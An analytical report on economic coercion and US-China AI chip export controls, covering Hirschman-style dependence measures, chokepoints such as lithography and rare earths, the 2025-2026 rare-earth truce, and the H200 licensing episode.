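The economist Albert Hirschman wrote the founding work on the subject, *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945), after watching Germany put economic pressure on its neighbours before the Second World War. He argued that trade gives a country power over a partner that needs the trade more. Both sides lose if the trade stops, so this power comes from asymmetric dependence, where one side would lose much more, and not from mutual dependence alone.

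Hirschman also devised a measure of concentration, now called the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which economists use mostly to study competition between companies. It is the sum of the squares of the suppliers' shares, so a single supplier gives an index of 1, and four equal suppliers give 4 × 0.25² = 0.25. Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2025) point out in *Putting Economics Back Into Geoeconomics* that Hirschman meant it to measure how much a country's trade exposed it to foreign pressure.

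In *Power and Interdependence* (1977), the political scientists Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye distinguished sensitivity from vulnerability. Sensitivity is the cost of a disruption before anyone has adjusted to it, and vulnerability is the cost that remains after they have adjusted. For the company that lost its chips, sensitivity was $4 million a month and vulnerability was $2 million. When sensitivity is high but vulnerability is low, a cut-off can cause alarm yet give the controller little lasting power.

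*Weaponized Interdependence* (2019), by Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman, examines networks rather than pairs of countries. Many networks, such as those for international payments, run through a few hubs. As *Indirect Geoeconomic Influence* (2026) summarises their argument, a state with jurisdiction over a hub can watch what passes through it (the "panopticon effect") and cut others off from it (the "chokepoint effect").

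Anthropic's history includes examples of both monitoring users and cutting them off. The company watched the 2025 espionage campaign through its own servers, and in June 2026 the Commerce Department used its authority over the company to cut off foreigners. The two powers conflict, because a government that cuts off a user can no longer watch that user, and frequent cut-offs encourage everyone else to leave the network.

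*Indirect Geoeconomic Influence* objects that Farrell and Newman derive the target's response from its place in the network and neglect its domestic politics. The objection is fair, because two countries with the same dependence may respond differently if one government can make its industries bear the loss and the other faces an election.

### A model of coercion

Dependence becomes leverage when someone attaches a demand to it. Clayton and colleagues model a powerful country, which they call a hegemon, that threatens to punish a target unless it does something it would rather not do. The target complies only if:

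cost of complying ≤ V(supplied) − V(cut off)

V is the target's own measure of how well off it is, so the right-hand side is what it would lose if the hegemon carried out the threat. That loss is also the most the hegemon can demand, because the target would refuse any demand that left it worse off than the punishment.

For a country that combines many inputs into a final product, the loss from a complete cut-off is:

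V(supplied) − V(cut off) = β × 1/(σ − 1) × log(1/(1 − Ω))

Ω is the share of the target's spending that goes on inputs the hegemon can withhold. σ measures how easily one input can replace another. β, which lies between 0 and 1, measures how strongly output responds to the quantity of inputs. The formula requires σ to be above 1, because at 1 or below, losing any single input stops production.

The table shows how much output the target loses if β is close to 1.

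| Ease of replacement (σ) | Hegemon controls 20% of spending | 40% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 (very hard) | 67% | 92% | Nearly all |
| 2 | 20% | 40% | 90% |
| 5 (easy) | 5% | 12% | 44% |

A hegemon that controls a fifth of a target's spending can reduce the target's output by two-thirds or by one-twentieth, depending on how easily the target can find substitutes. The model does not include change over time, but substitutes become easier to find as factories open and engineers redesign products, so a target may start near the top of the table and move down over the years. Its dependence then shrinks even if the hegemon's share of supply stays the same.

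A hegemon gains the most power from controlling the last few suppliers. With σ at 2, raising its share from 40 to 50 per cent adds 0.18 to the loss in the formula, while raising it from 80 to 90 per cent adds 0.69. Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026) conclude in *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation* that countries could gain much security by diversifying a few key inputs, without breaking up world trade. They estimate that American power rests mainly on financial services and Chinese power on manufacturing.

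The calculated effect of chip controls on China's whole economy is small because chips are a small share of its spending. The formula also uses one value of σ for all inputs, so it can't show the importance of an input that is cheap but irreplaceable. The formula is more useful for a single AI developer, which spends much of its budget on computing.

A threat also has to be credible. If the hegemon carries it out, its own companies lose a customer, so the hegemon may prefer to back down. Clayton and colleagues suggest that the hegemon can gain credibility because other targets are watching and will expect the same leniency if it lets one off.

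*A Framework for Geoeconomics* (Clayton et al., 2026) shows that a hegemon gets the most power by combining threats, so that it punishes a single act of defiance in as many relationships as it can. The United States did this when it demanded that European banks stop financing trade between Iran and third countries. Losing their dollar business would have hurt the banks far more than giving up their business with Iran.

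BIS's remote access rule relies on similar reasoning, because a single Chinese tenant can put a data centre's supply of future chips at risk. The threat will probably work better on operators that plan to expand than on those content to rent out their current chips until they wear out. Compliance could also be extremely expensive for an operator like DayOne, which gets most of its revenue from one customer, if that customer's computing does not qualify for an exemption.

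### What makes a chokepoint usable

A chokepoint gives a government usable leverage over a target under four conditions:

- **Few suppliers.** The target cannot simply buy from someone else.
- **Slow replacement.** Building a new source takes longer than the controller needs for its purpose.
- **Legal reach.** The controller can compel the suppliers, or persuade a government that can.
- **No equal weapon.** The target cannot do comparable damage in return.

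The table applies the first three to five supplies. The times are rough judgements, and they assume that the whole supply stops.

| Supply | Main suppliers | Whose law reaches them | When a cut-off hurts | Time to replace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme ultraviolet lithography machines | ASML | Dutch law, and American law through US parts | Over years, as new factories go without | A decade or more |
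| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | South Korean and American law | Within months | Several years |
| Nvidia's AI chips | Nvidia, then other US designers and Huawei | American law, except for Huawei | Over one or two years, as old chips fall behind | Several years |
| Cloud computing | Many companies | American law for US companies, and indirectly for users of US chips | The same day | Weeks or months, if others have spare chips |
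| Refined rare earths | Mostly Chinese companies | Chinese law | Weeks or months, once stocks run out | Several years |

ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines come closest to a textbook chokepoint. The company delivered its first prototypes in 2006, but chipmakers did not use the technology for mass production until about 2019. A newcomer could learn from ASML's example, but would still have to build up suppliers of mirrors, lasers and light sources. Clayton and colleagues point out that withholding the machines works only while China cannot buy or build close substitutes. China already owns many of ASML's older immersion machines, which some experts think can make 7-nanometre AI chips. The chokepoint therefore restricts the best chips much more than chips in general, and the United States needs Dutch cooperation to maintain it.

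High-bandwidth memory has three large suppliers, but Chinese buyers have little choice among them. Micron is American, and BIS claims authority over products from the Korean companies Samsung and SK Hynix through the foreign direct product rule. Both Korean companies are exposed to Chinese retaliation, however, because they have large factories in China that Beijing could obstruct. China has punished a memory maker before, barring operators of critical infrastructure from buying Micron's products in May 2023 after finding what it called security risks.

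Dependence on AI chip suppliers should be measured by how many would remain after a government restricted sales, not by how many companies are in the market. Nvidia, Google and Amazon together supply 96 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, but the same American officials can restrict all three, so a Chinese buyer in effect faces a single controller. Those officials can also legally restrict sales to a French company, but it can usually switch between American designers, so Nvidia alone has less power over it.

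Cloud computing is not a chokepoint on its own, because dozens of companies rent out chips and a customer can move its work from one to another if it can find the capacity. The United States has leverage over a cloud provider in Malaysia only because the provider needs American chips. If Huawei's chips became good and plentiful enough to fill data centres abroad, the United States would lose its leverage over those data centres.

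Rare earths are 17 metals, some of which are used in the powerful magnets in electric cars, wind turbines and missiles. Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026) says China refines more than 90 per cent of the world's supply. Exame's *China dá mais dois meses de trégua aos EUA* (2026) puts its share of refining capacity at about 70 per cent, which is closer to the usual figure for mining and may be a confusion of the two. The difference matters because, in the formula above, controlling 90 per cent of an input does nearly twice as much damage as controlling 70 per cent, if replacement is equally hard.

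Rare earths are easier to stockpile than chips, which is a weakness when they are used as a weapon. They do not go out of date, and a year of American imports costs little, so a government could afford to store several years' supply. But it would have to buy them before China cut off exports, and China would notice large orders.

### Judging dependence stage by stage

Suppose a country that buys all its AI chips from Nvidia starts buying half from AMD to reduce its dependence. Its Hirschman index for chip designers falls from 1 to 0.5, but its index for foundries is still 1 because TSMC manufactures both companies' AI chips. The country would keep half its supply if Nvidia stopped selling to it, but would lose all of it if TSMC stopped producing.

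After a disruption, the stage with the least remaining capacity limits chip supply. If the country moved 30 per cent of its orders to a Samsung foundry, it would keep at most 30 per cent of its supply after losing TSMC, and less if Samsung's chips needed memory or packaging that was no longer available. Adding suppliers at other stages would not raise that limit. Paying for a second designer would therefore do little to protect against a foundry failure, though it might lower prices.

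Two suppliers can also be subject to the same government. Nvidia and AMD have separate engineers and products, but one BIS rule can stop both from exporting. Buying from both therefore gives a country almost no protection against US controls, even if they use different foundries. The choice of foundry does matter to a country worried about an earthquake in Taiwan, whatever the designer's nationality.

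The United States, which imposes controls on AI chips, also depends on foreign production. American companies design nearly all the world's AI chips, but TSMC makes most of them in Taiwan, so a blockade of the island would cut off the United States along with everyone else. Measuring dependence only by where chips are designed would miss this and make the United States look almost independent.

*How Vulnerable is India's Economy to Foreign Sanctions?* (2026) argues that dependence in a supply network may not match risk. A German carmaker might buy no rare earths from China and still have to stop production because its Japanese magnet supplier has run out of Chinese dysprosium. Another company might buy a great deal directly from China and be safe because it holds two years' stock. Direct import figures are the easiest to find, but relying on them can lead to mistakes about which company is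 at risk.

The speed of a cut-off also varies by stage, and the cut-offs that hurt soonest are the quickest to recover from. Withdrawing a model or rented chips hurts the customer at once, but the customer can replace them fairly quickly. Withholding lithography machines lets the target's existing factories keep working, but the machines take a decade to replace. Withholding them is therefore a poor way to win a concession within a month, while withdrawing a model does little to slow an industry over ten years.

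### Retaliation and the rare-earth truce

The United States has had most trouble with the fourth condition, that the target cannot retaliate with equal force. *International Power* (2025) measures leverage by the share of a target's imports that comes from the coercer, giving more weight to goods that are hard to replace, and then adjusts for what the target can withhold in return. By this measure, a country's leverage over China depends partly on its own need for Chinese goods.

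China had already been responding with export controls of its own. In December 2024, it banned exports to the United States of gallium, germanium, antimony and certain very hard materials, and tightened its checks on graphite. Chipmakers and arms manufacturers use these materials. VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) reports that observers widely saw the ban as retaliation for the Biden administration's latest chip controls. In April 2025, after President Trump announced new tariffs, China began requiring export licences for seven rare earths. Carmakers soon ran short of magnets, and in May, Ford closed a factory in Chicago for a week.

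On 30 September 2025, BIS published what the trade calls the Affiliates Rule. According to the Federal Register notice, it extended Entity List restrictions to any company in which listed entities together owned at least 50 per cent, directly or indirectly. If one listed company held 30 per cent of a firm and another held 25 per cent, the rule would cover the firm even though neither held a majority. BIS aimed to stop listed companies from buying through subsidiaries it had not yet named.

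China announced its broadest rare-earth controls the next month. They covered five more elements and, for the first time, goods made abroad with Chinese rare earths. Under Notice 61 from China's Ministry of Commerce, a Japanese factory exporting $100,000 worth of covered magnets would have needed a Chinese licence if they contained $100 worth of Chinese dysprosium. The notice also provided for case-by-case review of materials going into advanced chips or AI with potential military uses. In controlling foreign-made goods, China copied the logic of the American foreign direct product rule, which also targeted the chip industry.

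Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, met in South Korea at the end of October, and the two governments then suspended several measures for a year. China suspended the October controls. In exchange, the United States suspended the Affiliates Rule, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026). The United States also held off on an additional 100 per cent tariff, Exame reports.

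BIS estimated in the Federal Register that suspending its rule would spare exporters only 245 licence applications over the year. That figure leaves out the cost of checking ownership and any sales that companies would have abandoned rather than apply for a licence. Even so, it suggests the United States gave up a fairly small control to get relief from a very large one. The exchange also gave China reason to think it could use rare earths to win further concessions.

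The suspensions were due to end in November 2026. In September, the two governments agreed to extend the whole deal to 10 January 2027, according to Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Until January 2027* (2026), and each then extended its own suspensions.

| Suspended measure | First suspension ran to | Extended to |
|---|---|---|
| China's rare-earth and related controls of October 2025 | 10 November 2026 | 10 January 2027 |
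| China's ban on gallium, germanium and antimony exports to the United States | 27 November 2026 | 27 January 2027 |
| The US Affiliates Rule | 9 November 2026 | 10 January 2027 |

China also extended for two months its suspension of an April 2025 ban on selling goods with military uses to 16 American entities, though exporters must still apply for licences (Xinhua, *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities*, 2026).

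The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) gives no reason for the extension beyond the need to prolong the suspension. Crowell & Moring stresses that BIS has suspended the rule without repealing it and can bring it back without further notice. Companies therefore have to keep their ownership records ready for a rule that may take effect in January, be postponed again or never apply.

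Both sides kept their older controls. Exporters in China still need case-by-case licences for the seven rare earths controlled since April 2025, including dysprosium and terbium. China still prohibits exports of dual-use goods to American military users. The United States has kept its chip controls and extended them to rented computing in November 2026.

China's Ministry of Commerce reacted to that extension on 17 November, the day after BIS filed the text. Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) reports that the ministry accused Washington of interfering in trade between Chinese companies and those of other countries, and of departing from what the two presidents had agreed. The ministry promised countermeasures if the United States insisted on "going its own way".

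A week later, the ministry extended the suspension of the ban on gallium, germanium and antimony. Zhou Mi, a researcher at a Chinese trade institute, told the Global Times that this showed continued goodwill. Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund, a Washington think tank, told VOA that the general licensing requirements remained and that the extension was only for two months. Both readings can be right, because China gives up little with a short extension and can still threaten to restore the ban in the next round of talks.

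New disputes have already reached those talks. The day after the gallium extension, Washington announced plans for a 20 per cent tariff on Chinese goods, and China again reserved the right to respond. Since October, China has also been preparing controls on AI technology itself. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) describes a proposal to restrict or prohibit exports of 23 AI technologies, in areas such as large models, AI agents, chip design and computing clusters. Exporters must register such exports while the government settles the list. These controls would matter most to foreigners who want Chinese expertise. American developers lead in most of these fields, so the controls would give China much less leverage over them than rare earths do.

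The record up to the start of December 2026 suggests that retaliation has a limited effect on American controls. It led Washington to suspend the Affiliates Rule but hasn't forced it to give up the main controls on chips, and the threat of retaliation didn't prevent the remote access rule. American officials designing the next control still have to consider the risk that retaliation will cause a magnet shortage in Detroit.

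### The objection that methods improve

Chatham House argues that chips are no longer a permanent chokepoint because developers increasingly improve models through better algorithms, designs and ways of running them. Its main example is DeepSeek, which released a strong model despite the controls and at far lower cost than its American competitors. If developers need fewer chips each year to reach a given result, denying them chips only delays their progress.

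The length of that delay is easy to estimate. Suppose a leading developer trains a model with a certain amount of computing power, and a restricted developer has only a tenth as much. If better methods cut the computing needed for the same capability by a factor g each year, the restricted developer can match the model once g multiplied by itself t times reaches 10:

t = log(10) / log(g)

If the requirement falls threefold a year, t is 2.1 years. If it falls sixfold, t is 1.3 years.

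*Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Anson Ho and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the computing needed to reach a set level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, falling by a factor of about 2.8 a year. The estimated halving time ranged from about five to fourteen months. At these rates, a tenfold shortage of computing would cause a delay of 2.2 years, with a range from 1.4 to 3.9. The estimates cover text-predicting models from before the recent growth of systems trained to reason step by step, so progress may well be faster now.

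The actual gap is much shorter than the formula implies. The Institute for Progress estimates that America has a sixteenfold lead in training capacity. By the formula, that lead would mean a delay of 2.5 years if the computing required fell threefold a year, or 1.5 years if it fell sixfold, but the institute finds a gap of six and a half months in practice. Better methods alone could explain this only if the computing required fell about 170-fold a year, which is far faster than any of the estimates above.

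Part of the explanation is probably that national capacity is the wrong measure. Several American companies split their country's chips, and each uses only some of its share for any one training run, while a Chinese developer can concentrate its chips on one. Distillation and published research shorten the delay further. The formula is a reasonable guide to the effect of better methods alone, but a poor forecast of when a particular Chinese model will appear.

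It also describes how long a restricted developer would take to match a model the leader already has. Suppose the leader starts with 10 times as much computing and quadruples it each year, the restricted developer's computing stays the same, and methods improve threefold a year for everyone. The restricted developer matches the leader's original model after 2.1 years. By then the leader has about 18 times as much computing as it started with, so its advantage has grown to more than 180 times. If the restricted developer doubled its computing each year, it would match the original model in 1.3 years but still fall further behind the leader.

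The objection is therefore strongest when the danger comes from a fixed level of capability. If a certain level of skill is enough to attack a power grid, a control on chips gives defenders a year or two to repair the grid's software, and the leader's own capabilities by then are irrelevant. Better methods are less of a problem for a government that wants to stay ahead, because they also make all the leader's chips more productive.

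Restricted developers may get new methods later than the leading companies, which publish less than they once did. Finding better methods takes many experiments, and these need chips, so a shortage of computing power can slow the progress that is supposed to make up for it.

The formula also leaves out the computing needed to serve users. A developer trains a model once but has to run it for every customer. If one copy of Kimi K3, which runs on 35 H100s, could serve 500 people at once, serving ten million at once would take 20,000 copies and 700,000 H100s. That is about 15 per cent of the computing power that the Institute for Progress attributes to China in 2026. Better methods reduce this burden too, but cheaper answers also attract more users and longer tasks. Marciniak accepts that smaller models and falling running costs make it easier to enter the market, but finds that they do not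 end the dependence on advanced chips and large clouds.

Chinese companies behave as if computing were still scarce. ByteDance and Alibaba applied to send 1.12 million H200s to Southeast Asia, which they probably would not have done if clever methods could replace the chips.

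## Refusing to sell or selling to keep buyers dependent

ByteDance and Alibaba asked for 1.12 million H200s. American officials could cite the size of that order as a reason to refuse it, if they want to slow China's AI developers, or to sell at least some of the chips, if they want those developers to keep relying on American technology.

Denial means withholding supply to delay a rival, while managed dependence means selling so that buyers keep using the seller's technology and the seller can influence them later. A set of controls can coherently pursue either aim, but hardly both, because the two aims call for different decisions at most stages of the supply chain.

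| Stage | Denial | Managed dependence |
|---|---|---|
| Chipmaking machines | Withhold | Withhold |
| Chips | Withhold | Sell older generations |
| Rented computing | Withhold | Rent, and watch the tenants |
| Closed models | Withhold | Offer as a service, and watch the users |
| Open weights | Discourage release of the strongest | Encourage release, so that others build on American models |

Both aims require withholding chipmaking machines, because China could use them to make its own chips. A government that bans chip sales but allows machine sales defeats both, since it gives Chinese chipmakers a captive market and the tools to supply it. To some extent, this combination already exists. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that ASML, which makes chipmaking machines, expects China to provide about 20 per cent of its revenue in 2026.

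A government can refuse to sell to some buyers while selling to others to keep them dependent. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 calls for exporting the full American "stack" of chips, models, software and standards to every country willing to join an American alliance, and for denying advanced computing to adversaries. The two aims conflict when officials want to sell to China, or when checks meant to keep chips out of China make American chips less attractive to Malaysia.

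### The case for denial

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made the argument from scarcity in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025). He thought that AI systems smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would take millions of chips to build, and that they might arrive in 2026 or 2027. The United States and China would both have such systems if China could get that many chips. Otherwise, the United States and its allies would have them alone for a time, and might make that lead last because AI can help build better AI. On this view, delaying China by a year or two matters a great deal if the delay comes at the right moment. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers, so it has a commercial interest in the conclusion.

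The case has bipartisan support in Congress. Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, sponsor the AI Overwatch Act, which would give Congress more oversight of chip exports. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) quotes their call to "cut off the various pathways through which China accesses advanced chips". Warren has described the programme as no chips for China, no chipmaking machines, and a tag on every chip that leaves the United States. She does not mention renting in that description, but the White House added provisions on overseas data centres to the bill.

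Banks has also argued that American buyers should come first, and his earlier Gain AI Act would have let them buy AI chips before any went to China. While chips are in short supply, selling one to a Chinese developer makes an American developer wait. This argument weakens once production catches up with demand.

Some of the evidence that denial hurts comes from China. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said that the November rule on remote access "sets everyone back in China", according to The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts*. Lau would like the rule lifted, so he may overstate the harm, but he also has a reason to play it down because he has investors to reassure. Hindustan Times' *China plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia whiplash* reports an Institute for Progress forecast that renting would provide nearly a third of China's advanced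 computing by the end of 2027 and smuggling another 7 per cent. If the forecast is right, perfect enforcement against both would remove almost two-fifths of China's advanced computing.

### The case for selling

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has long argued that keeping American chipmakers out of China helps their Chinese competitors. In May 2025, he called the controls a failure and said Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95 to 50 per cent in four years.

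His argument depends largely on software. Most AI developers write programs for CUDA, Nvidia's platform for programming its chips. Moving to Huawei requires rewriting and retesting parts of that code, so companies tend to stay with Nvidia while they can buy enough of its chips. Their engineers fix faults and write tools that make CUDA more useful to other developers. If these companies had to switch to Huawei, their engineers would improve Huawei's tools instead, and companies in other countries could adopt those tools along with Huawei's chips.

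The AI Action Plan applies similar reasoning to friendly countries, warning that they will turn to rivals of the United States if it doesn't supply them. An executive order issued the same day created the American AI Exports Program, under which groups of companies propose complete packages, from chips and data centres to models and applications. The Commerce Department selects some of these for federal support such as loans and guarantees. A country that buys a whole package has more to replace if it later wants to switch suppliers than one that buys only chips.

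Neither document recommends selling advanced chips to China, but officials have argued for it. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told CNBC in July 2025 that the United States should sell China enough to get its developers "addicted" to American technology. Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened* reports that officials later concluded that H200 sales could slow China's push for independence, as long as Nvidia withheld its newer Blackwell and Rubin chips. BIS head Jeffrey Kessler said in January 2026 that the sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem", according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026).

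This strategy needs a chip that is worse than the best American one but clearly better than the best Chinese one. The H200 has a TPP of 15,832. Huawei's 910C performs about 800 trillion operations per second at 16 bits, which gives it a TPP of about 12,800. Under the plan Huawei announced in September 2025, its Ascend 960 should reach about 16,000 at the end of 2027. Washington would then have to offer something newer. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* reports that President Trump has suggested allowing Blackwell sales in two or three years. If Huawei and Trump both keep to those dates, the United States could go a year or more without offering China a chip that beats Huawei's best on TPP.

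### How the time horizon decides

Amodei and Huang could agree on most of the facts and still disagree about policy, because they worry about different periods. In an invented example, China makes 30 units of computing power in the first year. If it can't buy foreign chips, its output grows by 50 per cent a year because domestic chipmakers have the whole market. If it can, it imports another 50 units a year, and its own output grows by 25 per cent.

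| Year | New computing under denial | New computing under sales |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 80 |
| 2 | 45 | 88 |
| 3 | 68 | 97 |
| 4 | 101 | 109 |
| 5 | 152 | 123 |

Denial keeps China's annual chip supply lower than selling would for four years, but makes it higher from the fifth. Chips last several years, so the accumulated total also matters, and it stays lower under denial until year 7. On these numbers, denial is the better policy for someone who expects the decisive period in AI to come within three years, and selling is better for someone planning for a decade.

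The result depends heavily on how much denial speeds up China's own production. If output under denial grew by only 30 per cent a year because China lacked machines, its new computing would not overtake the sales case until year 9. If domestic output grew at the same rate either way, denial would keep China 50 units behind every year. In the sales case, a threat to stop selling would also give Washington less influence over time, because American chips provide 63 per cent of China's new computing in year 1 but only 41 per cent in year 5.

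### The January 2026 rule

The rule that moved H200-class chips to case-by-case review reflects both aims. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) limited this review to chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 is well under both limits. AMD's MI325X has a TPP of about 20,900, so BIS seems to have drawn the line just above it. Blackwell chips for data centres are well over the TPP limit.

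An exporter has to show that its sales to China will not delay American orders or take factory capacity from American customers. The total computing power of the H200s it sends to China is also limited to half that of the H200s it has shipped to customers in the United States since the product went on sale. If Americans have bought a million, China can buy up to 500,000. BIS applies the limit to each product separately, so it doesn't restrict China to half of America's total computing power. Most of the growth in America's total comes from newer chips that China can't buy.

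An independent American laboratory must test a sample from every shipment, in the United States, to confirm that the chips are no more powerful than the licence application states. The laboratory may not have a financial stake in the buyer or the seller.

The customer checks also cover people other than the buyer. An applicant must list the intended remote users from China, Russia and six other places, and confirm that none of the chips will serve military or intelligence users. If the buyer rents out the chips, neither it nor the renters may pass model weights trained on them to undisclosed users without BIS's permission. BIS is thus using a chip licence to control models as well. These conditions are hard to verify, because American officials need Beijing's cooperation to inspect a data centre in China.

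BIS kept the presumption of denial for Chinese companies' sites outside China. ByteDance could therefore seek H200s for Beijing on better terms than for Johor, where American officials would probably find inspections easier. That makes little sense for a policy of managed dependence, which requires monitoring the customer.

The rule doesn't mention the government's 25 per cent charge on the sales. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, so the government collects the money as a tariff when chips made in Taiwan enter the United States on their way to China. The charge makes raising revenue another aim of the policy. It also raises the price of the American chip relative to Huawei's, which works against keeping buyers dependent.

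### What reached China

Nvidia hoped to begin shipping H200 chips to China by mid-February 2026, starting with 40,000 to 80,000 from stock, according to Business Standard's *Nvidia aims to begin H200 chip shipments to China by mid-February* (2025). In March, Huang said the company had orders and clearance from both governments and was restarting production. But Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, said it had approval for only a small number of chips and no revenue to report, according to dpa-AFX's *Nvidia Resumes H200 Chip Production For China After Receiving Purchase Orders* (2026). By May, the Commerce Department had cleared ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 chips, apparently per company, but Nvidia had still delivered none. The companies pulled back after guidance from the Chinese government, according to Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's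 coveted H200*.

Beijing had several reasons to discourage purchases. It wanted customers for Huawei and Cambricon, another Chinese chipmaker, and it did not want to rely more on American technology. It also reportedly feared that someone could build hidden weaknesses into the chips while they passed through the United States to be tested and taxed. A seller who says it wants buyers to be dependent also gives their government a good reason to refuse, and Lutnick's remark about addiction probably added to Beijing's reluctance. The *Financial Times* reported in August 2025 that senior Chinese officials had found the remark insulting and that regulators then discouraged companies from buying the H20, a weaker Nvidia chip.

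Some Nvidia H200 chips reached mainland China after July, when Chinese officials told companies they could have limited quantities for training models but should favor Chinese chips for running them. Total approvals might come to fewer than 200,000 chips. Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries* reports that most of the licensed chips had to stay in Hong Kong, which lacked the power capacity to run them. By November, several large internet companies had about 10,000 H200s each, and about 600,000 were waiting in Hong Kong, according to CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*.

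On 17 November 2026, Kress, by then interim chief executive, said Nvidia was no longer shipping licensed Hopper chips, the family that includes the H200, to China. She gave no reason, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. Nvidia had sold $2.4 billion of these chips to China in the previous quarter.

The sales figure is hard to reconcile with the stockpile. At $30,000 to $40,000 per chip, $2.4 billion buys 60,000 to 80,000 chips, while 600,000 would cost $18 billion to $24 billion. Perhaps Nvidia had not yet recorded most of the stockpiled chips as sold, or the stockpile figure, which comes from two unnamed people, may be too high. If the stockpile figure is right and Nvidia kept within the volume limit, the company must have shipped at least 1.2 million H200s to American customers.

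Chinese companies wanted the chips despite their government's reluctance. By the end of October, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan, about $900,000, for a server with eight H200s, roughly three times the price a year earlier. Beijing probably caused much of the shortage behind that price, since Washington had approved sales. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent also ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500 cards, a weaker Nvidia product that needs no special licence, for over $35 billion. Selling chips to keep buyers dependent seems to have worked with Chinese companies but not with their government, which decides what they may import.

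Guo Jiakun, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, called the November rule "economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction" and said it harmed Chinese companies and disrupted global supply chains, according to Rediff's *China slams US chip curbs ahead of Trump's APEC summit visit* (2026). Beijing can consistently object to an American ban while limiting imports itself, if it wants to decide for itself how dependent its companies become. Still, 600,000 undelivered chips weaken the claim that Washington alone is interfering with normal trade.

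The US government has meanwhile sent mixed signals about its aim. In November, BIS restricted remote access while Trump lobbied Nvidia's board to bring back Huang, the best-known advocate of sales. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the scandal around Huang strengthened the push for stricter controls in both parties. On 3 December, sponsors got the last senator's approval they needed to add three bills to the annual defence bill: the AI Overwatch Act, the Chip Security Act and the Match Act, which targets chipmaking machines. Both houses still had to pass the defence bill.

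### Do controls cause self-sufficiency?

Opponents of strict controls often cite satellites. In 1998, Congress put commercial communications satellites under the same export rules as missiles. Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), by a former congressman who voted for the change, argues that foreign manufacturers responded by building satellites without American parts and advertising them as free of American rules.

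The comparison is limited because European companies already knew how to build satellites and had to replace only some components, while a Chinese chipmaker also has to replace lithography machines that only ASML makes. The precedent is a better guide to what buyers in third countries might do once they have a second supplier.

Applied to AI chips, the argument needs five premises.

1. Chinese customers who can't buy American chips buy Chinese ones. This is largely true. When BIS restricted remote access, shares in SMIC, which makes Huawei's chips, rose by as much as 9 per cent, as The Business Times' *US chip curbs force Xi Jinping to weigh response before Trump summit* (2026) reports. Shares in the AI developers MiniMax and Z.AI fell by more than 6 per cent. Investors evidently expected the rule to help chipmakers and hurt developers. Beijing's import limits have the same two effects, however,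 so Washington isn't responsible for all of the extra demand.

2. More customers lead to more and better chips. Customers find faults, pay for research and improve the software. But if Huawei already sells everything it can make, more orders raise its prices before they raise its output. To expand, its suppliers need machines and memory, which the United States also restricts.

3. China would have built less without the controls. Nobody can observe this directly, and much of the dispute turns on it.

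4. Selling American chips would slow China's effort. For this to happen, Beijing must let companies buy them, and the companies must then buy fewer Chinese chips. Officials in Beijing considered requiring a set ratio of domestic chips with every H200 purchase. Under such a scheme, each American sale would bring a Chinese one with it.

5. The influence that Washington loses later is worth more than the delay it gains now. Someone who expects transformative AI within a few years will reject this premise even if the other four are true.

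Townhall adds that lost sales leave American companies with less money for research, which is a reasonable concern for a company with chips to spare. The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026) reports a forecast by the investment bank Jefferies that the November rules could cut Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion next year. Kress said that other customers were waiting for the same chips and that the rules would not affect total revenue. If she is right, Nvidia will lose revenue only when supply catches up with demand.

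### What China would have built anyway

China began building up its own chip industry well before the controls on AI chips. Beijing set up a national chip investment fund in 2014, and its 2015 industrial plan called for much greater self-sufficiency in important components. Huawei announced its first Ascend AI chip in 2018. By July 2022, three months before BIS's first AI chip controls, analysts had found that SMIC was making a 7-nanometre chip. China also built up its solar and electric car industries without an American export ban to prompt it.

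The effort grew after 2022, but it was already growing before the AI controls. The chip fund raised about 139 billion yuan in its first round, about 204 billion in its second in 2019, and 344 billion in its third in 2024. The earlier growth may also partly reflect American pressure, since Washington put Huawei on the Entity List in 2019.

If American controls drive China's effort to make its own chips, relaxing them should weaken that effort. Washington relaxed them in January 2026, and Beijing responded by limiting purchases and steering companies towards domestic chips. This is better evidence than the trend, and it suggests that China now wants independence whether or not it can buy American chips.

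It doesn't show that China would have wanted independence as strongly without the controls. The cut-offs of 2019 and 2022 may have convinced Beijing that it could never again rely on American supply, and one year of licensed sales would not change that. If so, the controls caused much of China's push for independence, but lifting them would no longer reduce it. That would support criticism of the original decision without giving much reason to sell now.

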